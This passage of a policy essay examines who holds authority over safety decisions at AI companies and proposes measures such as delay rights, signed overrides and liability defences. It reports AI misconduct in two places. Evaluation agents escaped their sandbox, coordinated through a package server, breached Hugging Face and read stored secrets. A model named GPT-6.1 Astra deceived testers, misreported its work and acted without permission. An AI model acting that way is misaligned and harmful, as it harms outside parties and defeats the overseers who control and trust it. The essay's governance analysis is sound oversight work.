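Candela explained his own move cheerfully, saying that he had gone into management in 2009, felt increasingly out of touch with practical work and wanted to write code again. An OpenAI spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the Preparedness Framework. Nothing in either account suggests that OpenAI punished him, but the company did not announce the change. The public learned that the post was empty some weeks later, from his LinkedIn page.

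Scandinaro came from Anthropic to fill the post that OpenAI had advertised in December 2025. About five months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded his team and divided its work among other senior staff at the company. OpenAI told The Next Web that the team still existed, and that the research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical weapons, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety.

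According to both accounts, different people now lead the work on each risk, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. For a board or regulator, the important change is that the head of preparedness has moved to a narrower job. Jain may have taken over the whole responsibility, but OpenAI has not published what authority she has over launches.

### Johannes Heidecke and the merger with research

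Johannes Heidecke ran OpenAI's safety systems, including its tests for dangerous capabilities, from 2024 until July 2026. He left after a reorganisation put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had also placed safety under a research leader less than two years earlier. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the reorganisation would involve safety staff earlier. Heidecke did not publicly blame the reorganisation for his departure, and it is unclear whether it was the reason he left.

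The reorganisation changed who could overrule his successor, Jain, who first took the job on an interim basis. She has to persuade a manager who is also responsible for research before she can reach Chen or Altman. That adds a step for any objection, although the manager may also become an ally with more influence than she has.

### People who left and said why

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's leaders on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. OpenAI supported his decision to do independent research, then moved his team's members to other departments.

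Brundage was an adviser, so limits on what he could publish took away part of the little power he had. He also thought he could influence policy more from outside, which is a good reason to leave even a company that listens to its advisers. He did not complain that Altman had ignored him on a particular model.

Mrinank Sharma led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against misuse. He resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI and biological weapons. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work, but that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

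Anthropic's correction was fair, because some coverage had made him sound more senior than he was. The letter was too general to show what the pressure at Anthropic was or whether anyone had overruled him. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within about a week, which probably drew more attention to each of them.

David Robinson, who had led the safety team's transparency work and written the safety reports for 12 launches, made a more specific criticism when he left OpenAI in October 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and was not taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

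Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and busy airports, which plan slowly and use several layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also called for a new science of controlling dangerous AI agents. He did not think regulation alone would be enough, because he saw the problem as cultural, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

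If Robinson is right about the culture, giving the safety lead a veto would help less than it appears to. A lead who has to use it against impatient colleagues every few weeks will eventually tire or lose their colleagues' support. But I think authority and culture are harder to separate than his argument implies. In American nuclear plants, licensed control room operators have the authority to shut down a reactor they believe is unsafe. Operators who know they can do this, and that their managers will support them, have a reason to look for problems.

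### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. The company said it would keep investing in safe AI and that the researchers would be closer to the products. OpenAI gave much the same reason when it merged teams three years later.

In January 2026 CNN reported that three people who worked on safety at xAI, including its head of product safety, had recently left. At the time, users were getting xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. None of the three publicly gave a reason for leaving. A source told CNN that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok. This is the closest parallel to the OpenAI cases, but it is an inference that the departures were linked to the restrictions.

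Google DeepMind has had no comparable public break with a safety lead, but it did miss a commitment when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune described this as a violation of promises Google had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. Google called the release experimental and published a report some weeks later. Someone at Google presumably knew the report was late, but the public does not know whether that person objected.

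### How much the departures prove

Other executives left OpenAI at a similar rate. Business Insider counted 12 executive departures in 2026 by August, according to The Next Web. They included Brad Lightcap, a former finance and operating chief who wanted to start something new, and Fidji Simo, who stepped down because of illness. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced her departure after eight months, which makes the short tenures of the heads of preparedness look less unusual.

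Chance could easily produce such a pattern. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fifth of a company's leaders leave or change jobs each year, whatever they work on, and that six of them work on safety. The chance that at least three of those six will leave or change jobs in a given year is about 10%. An outsider would suspect a purge, but among a dozen such companies, this would happen at one or more of them in most years.

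Public statements are a poor guide to why people leave. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised after Vox reported this, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Many former employees still hold shares, and most want another job in the industry, so some grievances have probably stayed private. But people who leave may also exaggerate how badly a company treated them.

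Leike, Brundage and Robinson cited resources, freedom to publish and culture as their reasons for leaving. These are serious complaints, but none of them was that the chief executive launched a particular model after a safety lead had asked for a delay. The departures therefore support the view that safety staff at OpenAI often had less influence than they wanted, but they give little direct evidence about whether the chief executive overruled safety leads on launches.

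### Tests that had to fit the launch date

A company can defeat a safety lead by leaving too little time for tests, without formally overruling them. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported two months later that the preparedness team had squeezed its tests into about a week. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that the tests were sufficient but that OpenAI was rethinking how it did them.

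A week of testing may have been enough for GPT-4o, which didn't turn out to have dangerous hacking or weapons capabilities. But the company set the release date before the team had tested the model. If the team had found something worrying on the last day, it would have had no time to investigate and no authority to extend the testing. It would have had to recommend a delay on weak evidence or approve a model it did not fully understand.

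The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not very fair. Better automation could explain part of the cut. A safety lead may never formally object to a shorter schedule, in which case there is no override to record.

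During Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, a lawyer for Musk made the more serious allegation that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, said that a board could not accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra. He was answering a hypothetical question, not testifying that it had happened.

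### The evaluation that continued after 27 June

The best-documented case of an AI company failing to stop something happened during internal testing. In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on unreleased models, including ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each copy of a model, called an agent, was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Instead, the agents left notes for one another in Artifactory, a service that stored software packages, and exploited it to get internet access.

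OpenAI staff had several chances to stop them, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and other accounts describe.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet | The leaders who later handled the incident did not learn how serious it was |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents moving through the network | Let the evaluation continue |
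| 4 and 5 July | Agents had crashed Artifactory | Rebuilt it, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of login credentials | Began stopping the evaluation |

Between the second and fourth of those dates, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

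Axios reported that on-call staff "determined" on 27 June that the evaluation did not need to stop. Not For Private Gain wrote that the responders had "advised" that stopping it "was not required". Who was responsible depends on which word is accurate. If the responders made the decision, a few on-call engineers could have stopped the evaluation and chose not to. If they only gave advice, somebody else could have overruled them, perhaps the researcher running the evaluation, and OpenAI has not identified that person.

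The responders may have judged reasonably given what they knew. They saw some odd network traffic during a hacking test, where odd traffic is normal. A different team had seen the message board a month earlier, but its warning had not reached the leaders who handled the July incident. OpenAI later found that its best monitoring system, which it was not running on these evaluations, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

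To intervene on 27 June, a safety lead would have needed authority over internal tests and a rule that such alerts must reach them. Even with both, the lead might have agreed with the engineers. Giving the head of preparedness a veto over launches would not have helped, because nobody was launching anything. The stronger criticism is that staff restarted the evaluations on 7 July, after agents had crashed a company server. By then there was more evidence, and someone senior had time to ask what had caused the crash.

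OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". For the most serious alerts, it now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. I think this pause rule is the most useful change in decision rights to come out of the incident. It requires someone to justify continuing, where previously someone had to justify stopping, so an engineer on night duty doesn't have to win an argument with a senior researcher. OpenAI has not published what happens to a responder who pauses an expensive run for no good reason. Responders will use the rule more readily if there is no penalty.

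### Who answered for the Hugging Face attack

The on-call engineers were closest to the failure, which made them obvious candidates for what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. OpenAI did not name or publicly blame them. It described the breach as a systemic failure of alignment and security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. In its summary, it accepted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

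Senior people at OpenAI answered in general terms. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the president, avoided journalists' questions two days after the company admitted its role, saying that the company was still investigating. A spokesperson pointed to oversight by the Safety and Security Committee. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, later said the escaped model had gone unmonitored because the company had underestimated it. None of them publicly accepted responsibility for the decision on 27 June.

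Heidecke had announced his departure days before the attack, and Scandinaro moved to his new job a few weeks after it. Nothing public connects either man with the decision to continue. But a regulator asking in August who had been in charge of safety on 27 June would have found that both of the obvious people had left their posts.

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the request covered only 7 to 13 July. The reviewers read about 1,300 transcripts and could study how the agents behaved during the main attack, but the decision on 27 June was made ten days before that period began. A review of who had decided what would have needed emails and interviews more than transcripts.

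Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve documents, and weeks later, in August, Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. In Europe, the duty to report serious incidents applies to models a company has put on the market, but the model that did most of the damage was never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

So far, no one at any level has taken the blame in the Hugging Face case, so there has been no scapegoating. That may be fair to the engineers, but it leaves the board without a clear answer about whose judgment to trust next time.

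### The delays that Zico Kolter described

AI companies have also stopped or delayed models. The clearest evidence of an independent check comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In November 2025 he told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for delays until OpenAI met certain conditions, but declined to say whether it had ever done so (Fortune, 2025). Six months later, under oath in Musk's lawsuit, he testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said that in many other cases its requests for more information had held up a model, and that nobody had pushed back.

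Kolter had a reason to present the committee as effective, but inventing delays that OpenAI's documents could disprove would have been a serious risk. His account is therefore good evidence that the committee has influenced launches. It is weaker evidence of how the committee would fare in a dispute, since nobody resisted its requests. A committee that won only half of its disputes would still win two out of two a quarter of the time. Kolter didn't name the models or say how long the delays lasted, so a request might have delayed a launch by three days or three months.

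One possible example is the open-weight model that OpenAI postponed in July 2025 and released the following month. Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests and could not take the model back once people had downloaded it (OECD, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2025). He did not mention the committee, and the delay may have had nothing to do with it.

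### Astra's slowdown and the cancelled successor

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It slowed development until it had suitable safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required, and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

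OpenAI's handling of Astra is good evidence that a written threshold can affect a company's plans even when the safety lead has no veto. OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance, its staff reported that Astra might have reached it, and the company acted before release. OpenAI had to rebuild much of its research infrastructure and now uses about 20% extra computing power to monitor the workloads concerned.

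But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to look careful at the time, because it was recovering from the Hugging Face attack and preparing to sell shares to the public. It has not announced who made the decision or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a longer pause than the one it got.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September is more informative about the safety lead. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. In tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain told the Wall Street Journal the model fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI confirmed the decision shortly before its developer conference.

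Deception is not one of the three dangers that the Preparedness Framework tracks, so no threshold forced OpenAI to cancel the launch. Somebody had to judge that the model was not good enough and persuade the company to give up the launch. Since Jain publicly explained the reasons, she or her staff probably made that case. The cancellation is the best evidence for Chen's argument that safety staff inside research can change a launch.

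The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra does not prove that Jain could have stopped the model if Altman had disagreed. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so cancelling its successor cost OpenAI less than if it had had nothing new to sell. A model that lies about its work is also a worse product, so safety staff and product managers may have wanted the same thing.

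### Anthropic's pause

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026, days before OpenAI described its training pause, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. By the autumn, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. He also delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building the next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

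Amodei announced the pause in an essay on his own website, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called the company's measures voluntary and unilateral, and hoped to formalise them over time. The public does not know whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer asked for the pause, or whether the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust voted on it. Anthropic's policy lets the company pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, so Amodei did not need a safety lead's objection to start the pause, and he would not need a safety lead's consent to end it.

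The announced pause also applies only to general release, so it does not by itself prevent Anthropic from using a new model internally or giving selected customers access. OpenAI's agents did their damage during internal use.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. If that is typical, a chief executive may lose less by waiting than assumed in the model of objections, and a safety lead may win an objection more easily. One day's trading is weak evidence, though. Investors may have expected worse news, or thought a six-week delay would cost little while Anthropic's existing models sold well. They might react differently to a six-month delay while a rival launched something better.

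### Who ordered each stop

In June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic take its Mythos model and a companion model offline under an emergency export control directive that cited national security, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The government also asked to review who could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Anthropic order shows that an outside body can stop a model quickly, but that it may do so for reasons a safety lead may not share.

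| Stop | Who made it public | Who ordered it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI delays, dates unknown | Kolter, in court | The Safety and Security Committee asked, and OpenAI agreed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Altman | Not disclosed | More safety tests |
| Anthropic's Mythos and a companion, June 2026 | Press reports | US government | National security |
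| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Possible Critical hacking ability |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Jain and OpenAI | Not disclosed | Deception and acting without permission |
| Anthropic's general releases, November 2026 | Amodei | Not disclosed, though Amodei announced it | Safety and security need to catch up |

There is no public evidence that a safety lead gave the order in any of these cases. Safety leads may still have had influence, and the GPT-6.1 case suggests that they sometimes had a lot. But influence that depends on a willing chief executive can disappear when the chief executive changes their mind. Cases where the chief executive wanted to launch would test that influence.

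### Records that would settle the question

A few documents could answer most of what remains unclear about OpenAI. For 27 June, the missing records are those that identify which job carried the authority to stop the evaluation, and whether the person in that job, Heidecke, Scandinaro or the committee heard about the alert. For Astra and GPT-6.1, they are the Safety Advisory Group's dated recommendations and management's replies. From these, readers could tell whether management slowed Astra out of caution before the group recommended it, or only after several requests, which would mean that the group's persistence worked slowly.

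Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September to publish when and how the committee had required changes or delays, what staff it had, and what it had learned about the earlier security failures. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require a public report on its mission at least once a year, which would be a natural place for this information. The company has good reasons to withhold some details, since describing a flaw can help attackers, but it could still publish the date of each objection, the objector's job title and the result.

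The attorneys general can ask OpenAI for this information without waiting for the company to volunteer it. Their agreements include regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, and California's lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Anthropic has no equivalent agreement, so its board or the Trust would have to decide to publish who asked for the November pause. The most useful record from either company would be of a launch that went ahead after a safety lead had asked for more time, but management has the least reason to release such a record.

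## Ways to match personal liability with decision rights

Companies and lawmakers can match a safety lead's liability to the lead's authority by giving the lead enough power to make a penalty fair, or by reducing the penalty to fit the power the lead already has. No AI law yet makes a safety lead personally liable for a launch, so companies could write most of these measures into their policies and contracts before a legislature sets any penalty. Each measure has a weakness that a chief executive determined to launch could exploit.

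### A right to delay

Under a delay right, the safety lead can hold a release for a set number of days by giving written notice, without anyone else's approval. American merger law works similarly. Companies planning a large merger must notify the competition authorities and usually wait 30 days before completing it. The authorities get that time without having to show that the merger would do harm, and they can extend it by asking for more information.

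The fixed limit makes the right easier to grant, since a mistaken hold delays the launch by only 14 days. But a chief executive who expects a hold can get around it by scheduling the launch two weeks early, or by handing over the finished model so late that the lead spends the whole period running tests. Starting the clock only when the lead has the final model and its test results would prevent the late handover.

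The chief executive could also give the model to selected customers or the company's own staff and say it has not launched. The Hugging Face attack came from internal testing, so a right to delay should apply before the first internal use, not only before the public launch.

### Joint sign-off

US airlines require joint sign-off from the captain and a dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground. Each may sign the release only if they believe the flight can be made safely, and if they disagree, the flight does not depart. Anthropic's 2025 policy required its safety lead and chief executive to decide jointly but had no such rule for a deadlock.

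Sending a deadlock to the board is the obvious solution for an AI company, but the company also needs a rule for whether the model can launch before the board decides. The chief executive has a strong reason to convene the directors quickly if the launch must wait, and a strong reason to delay if it can go ahead.

The easiest way for a company to avoid joint sign-off is to classify a release as a minor update that needs no signatures, so the lead should decide which releases count as minor. The company could also launch while the lead is on holiday and get a more agreeable colleague to sign, so the lead would need to choose a deputy in advance. Yazad Bajina, an executive at a company that sells services to law firms, says in *Accountability has to live within governance, not with one person* that compliance at some British firms stalls when the responsible officer is ill or on leave.

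A signature also makes the lead answerable for the outcome, and a chief executive can exploit this by pressing the lead to sign the night before launch. If the lead gives in, both will be held responsible for the result, even though only the chief executive wanted to launch. Joint sign-off suits a lead who can risk losing the job, so it needs some protection against dismissal.

### Access to the board and protection from dismissal

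Under EU banking law, the head of a bank's risk function can go directly to the board in its supervisory role, and the bank can't remove that person without the board's prior approval. Under EU data protection law, companies may not dismiss or penalise data protection officers for doing their job.

The bank rule is harder to evade, because an employer can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal. But a chief executive can still keep the lead in the job while moving their staff, cutting their bonus or adding a manager above them. A reorganisation in July 2026 added a layer of management above OpenAI's safety chief. A consent rule should therefore cover changes to pay, reporting line and team as well as dismissal.

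A chief executive who could not dismiss the lead might well dismiss the staff who run the tests, and the lead depends on them for evidence. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's latest firings show the danger of leaving companies to supervise themselves. He is not a neutral observer, because he helps AI whistleblowers speak out.

Direct access to the board helps a safety lead only as far as the board is independent and attentive. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leadership would brief its Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for major releases. A lead who attended those briefings could correct a misleading summary on the spot, which is easier than asking for a special meeting to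 contradict the chief executive.

Safety leads also need access before a dispute begins. The New York City Bar Association warned that compliance officers have a harder time anticipating risks when firms keep them out of strategic decisions. A safety lead who first hears of a product when it needs approval has the same problem.

### A protected budget

Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a commitment can fail if nobody outside management can enforce it, as happened with OpenAI's 2023 promise of a fifth of its computing power for safety work. A company can also nominally meet a staffing commitment by counting product engineers as safety staff, or by approving posts and then taking a year to fill them.

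A budget that describes what the lead must be able to do would be harder to game. For example, the board could require that the lead's team be able to repeat the two most important tests on any model within five days, using its own staff and computers. If the team can't, the board will know before the next launch. A chief executive could still keep good people off the team by paying other researchers more, and a budget rule probably can't prevent that entirely.

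### How the EU code divides responsibility

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most detailed public rules on these questions for AI companies. It is voluntary, and companies can comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026.

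Companies that sign the code must allocate four responsibilities for "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. Regulators will presume that a company's allocation is adequate if it follows the one described in the code's safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Example in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the whole process | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body | Risk committee |
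| Ownership: managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risks | Head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run that work | Chief risk officer |
| Assurance to the board that the process is adequate | An internal auditor, with outside help where appropriate | Chief audit executive |

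The executives who build and sell the model own its risks. The person whose role is closest to a safety lead's checks them, and must not also be responsible for research or products. This division addresses much of the scapegoating problem. OpenAI's current structure fits the ban on combined roles poorly, because its safety teams report to a vice president who is also responsible for research. OpenAI could give the monitoring job to another executive, or argue that its current arrangement suits the company.

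Signatories must also ensure that each of these people has appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, though the code sets no amounts. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include letting staff challenge decisions and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

The code is weakest on launch decisions. A signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, but the code doesn't specify who decides this and gives the monitoring executive no veto. Companies also set their own standard of acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they have to define the standard in advance, which stops them from relaxing it just before a launch.

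The company must explain to the EU's AI Office how it decided to proceed, normally by the day the model goes on the market. It must state whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, but the code does not expressly require it to state whether its own safety lead objected. A chief executive could describe the process accurately and leave out the objection. Adding a line to the report about any unresolved internal disagreement would fix this with almost no extra work.

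### Outside evaluators with inside access

A chief executive can dismiss a safety lead who reports an inconvenient result, but not outside evaluators employed by another organisation. These evaluators can therefore strengthen the lead's position even if they have no authority over launches. In September 2026, Amodei called for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access much like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

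Anthropic began on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for METR and named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. It said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

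METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic within three weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An employee with that view would have needed either permission or considerable courage to publish it.

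However, Anthropic kept control of the evidence. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted and to share its main conclusions, so readers know what METR thinks but can check little of its reasoning.

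OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a narrow subject.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish what employees say, unless it can establish the facts itself |
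| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

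Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, under terms that let them explain their limits in public (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

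The access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week pilot is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

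These restrictions matter for a safety lead because Slack messages and informal conversations are where an assessor would learn that someone had asked for a delay and been refused. Assessors who see only models and test results can find a dangerous flaw without discovering that management already knew.

A chief executive has several other ways to limit the programme. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. It could schedule an assessment to end after a launch, or not renew it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such programmes may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Amodei wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, which would at least stop a company from ending the arrangement when it became awkward.

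Transluce's terms contain the most promising answer to Apollo's concern. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access directly to the committee. A safety lead would be much harder to ignore if the committee had an outside report that matched the lead's warning. The lead would also be easier to blame if outside testers found something the lead's own team had missed. That accountability is reasonable because the testing is the lead's job.

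### Overrides that the chief executive has to sign

The other route leaves the decision where it is and makes whoever decides liable for it. British government has a well-tested version. The most senior official in each department answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the official thinks wasteful or improper, the official asks for a written direction. The official must then follow the direction, and the minister takes responsibility for it.

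In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the Home Office's most senior civil servant, could not conclude that a plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda would be value for money. Priti Patel, the home secretary, directed him in writing to go ahead. The next government abandoned the scheme in 2024 and put its cost at £700 million. Nobody could plausibly blame Rycroft for the decision, but the spending went ahead and Patel faced no legal penalty for signing the direction.

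An AI company could require the chief executive to sign a similar document before launching against the safety lead's advice. It should describe the danger in the lead's words, give the chief executive's reasons for accepting it, and go to the board before the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed this kind of record.

A chief executive can most easily avoid signing an override by making sure the lead never objects. They can ask the lead to "keep working with the product team" until the launch has happened, or offer a small concession in return for withdrawing the advice. The policy could counter this by requiring a written recommendation on every major launch, so that failing to give one would breach the policy. The chief executive could also have a deputy sign instead. OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive designate someone else to make the final decision, and an override rule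 would have to forbid that or hold both people responsible.

### A defence for a recorded objection

A law that made safety leads liable could excuse anyone who had objected in writing. Under Delaware company law, for example, directors who approve an unlawful dividend can be personally liable for it, but a director who dissents can avoid liability by having the dissent entered in the minutes.

This changes the earlier model of when a lead objects, in which *p* is the chance of harm, *L* the lead's penalty and *c* the cost of objecting. With the defence, a lead who objects loses only *c*, whether or not the objection works, so objecting is the better choice whenever

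*p* × *L* > *c*

The chance of success no longer affects the lead's decision to object. With *p* at 10%, *L* at 100 and *c* at 5, *pL* is 10, which exceeds *c*, so the lead objects even if nobody ever listens.

| Rule | Chance that an objection succeeds (*a*) | What the lead does | Chance of harm | Lead's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.2 | Stays silent | 10% | 10 |
| Defence for a recorded objection | 0.2 | Objects | 8% | 5 |
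| Same defence, chief executive never listens | 0 | Objects | 10% | 5 |
| Same defence, and a penalty that deters the chief executive from overriding | 1 | Objects | 0% | 5 |

The defence is fair to the lead in every row, but the public is hardly safer until the last row, where the person who signs the override also faces a penalty. The earlier figure of 500 for deterring a chief executive holds only if punishment is certain to follow harm, which it rarely is. If prosecutors have only a 20% chance of proving who decided and what they knew, the penalty has to exceed 2,500. A signed override that raises the chance to 80% lowers that threshold to 625, so it can deter as much as quadrupling the penalty.

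The defence also gives the lead an incentive to object to everything. At these figures, the lead objects to any launch with more than a 5% chance of harm. If objecting became so routine that *c* fell to 1, the threshold would drop to 1%, and the chief executive would receive many near-identical warnings. Limiting the defence to the particular danger the lead described would help, because a vague memo about "possible misuse" would then offer no protection if someone used the model to make a toxin. The lead would also remain liable for careless tests, even after objecting.

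### Insurance and indemnity

Companies commonly buy insurance that pays directors' and senior officers' legal costs and settlements, and many also promise to indemnify them, or cover those losses directly. Delaware law also lets a company indemnify an employee who acted in good faith.

If the company wants to blame the lead, it can argue that they acted in bad faith and refuse to pay what it promised. The lead may also share an insurance policy with directors and executives, who could use up its limit first. A separate policy in the lead's own name that continues for several years after they leave would avoid both problems, but it would not restore their reputation or lift a ban.

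Generous insurance can also cancel the effect of the objection defence. Suppose insurance pays 80 of the lead's penalty of 100. Objecting now saves the lead only 10% of 20, or 2, and costs 5, so the lead is again better off staying silent. Insurers and companies should therefore pay for a lead's legal defence, because legal fees can ruin an innocent person, but leave at least part of any final penalty uncovered.

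### A public statement on departure

American public companies must announce a change of auditor and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one. The old auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Similar rules apply when a director resigns over a disagreement. These rules don't cover safety leads, even at listed AI companies.

An equivalent right would let a departing lead publish a short statement of unresolved safety disagreements, once the company had removed details that could help attackers. The threat of publication might do more good than the statement itself, particularly in the months before a share sale.

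A safety lead who leaves the post should have a duty to file a statement, even if it says that there was nothing to report. Otherwise, a chief executive could buy the lead's silence with a generous settlement. The duty should also apply to leads who stay at the company in another role. All three of OpenAI's heads of preparedness moved to other work inside the company, so a rule that covered only people who left the company would have produced no statement from any of them at the time.

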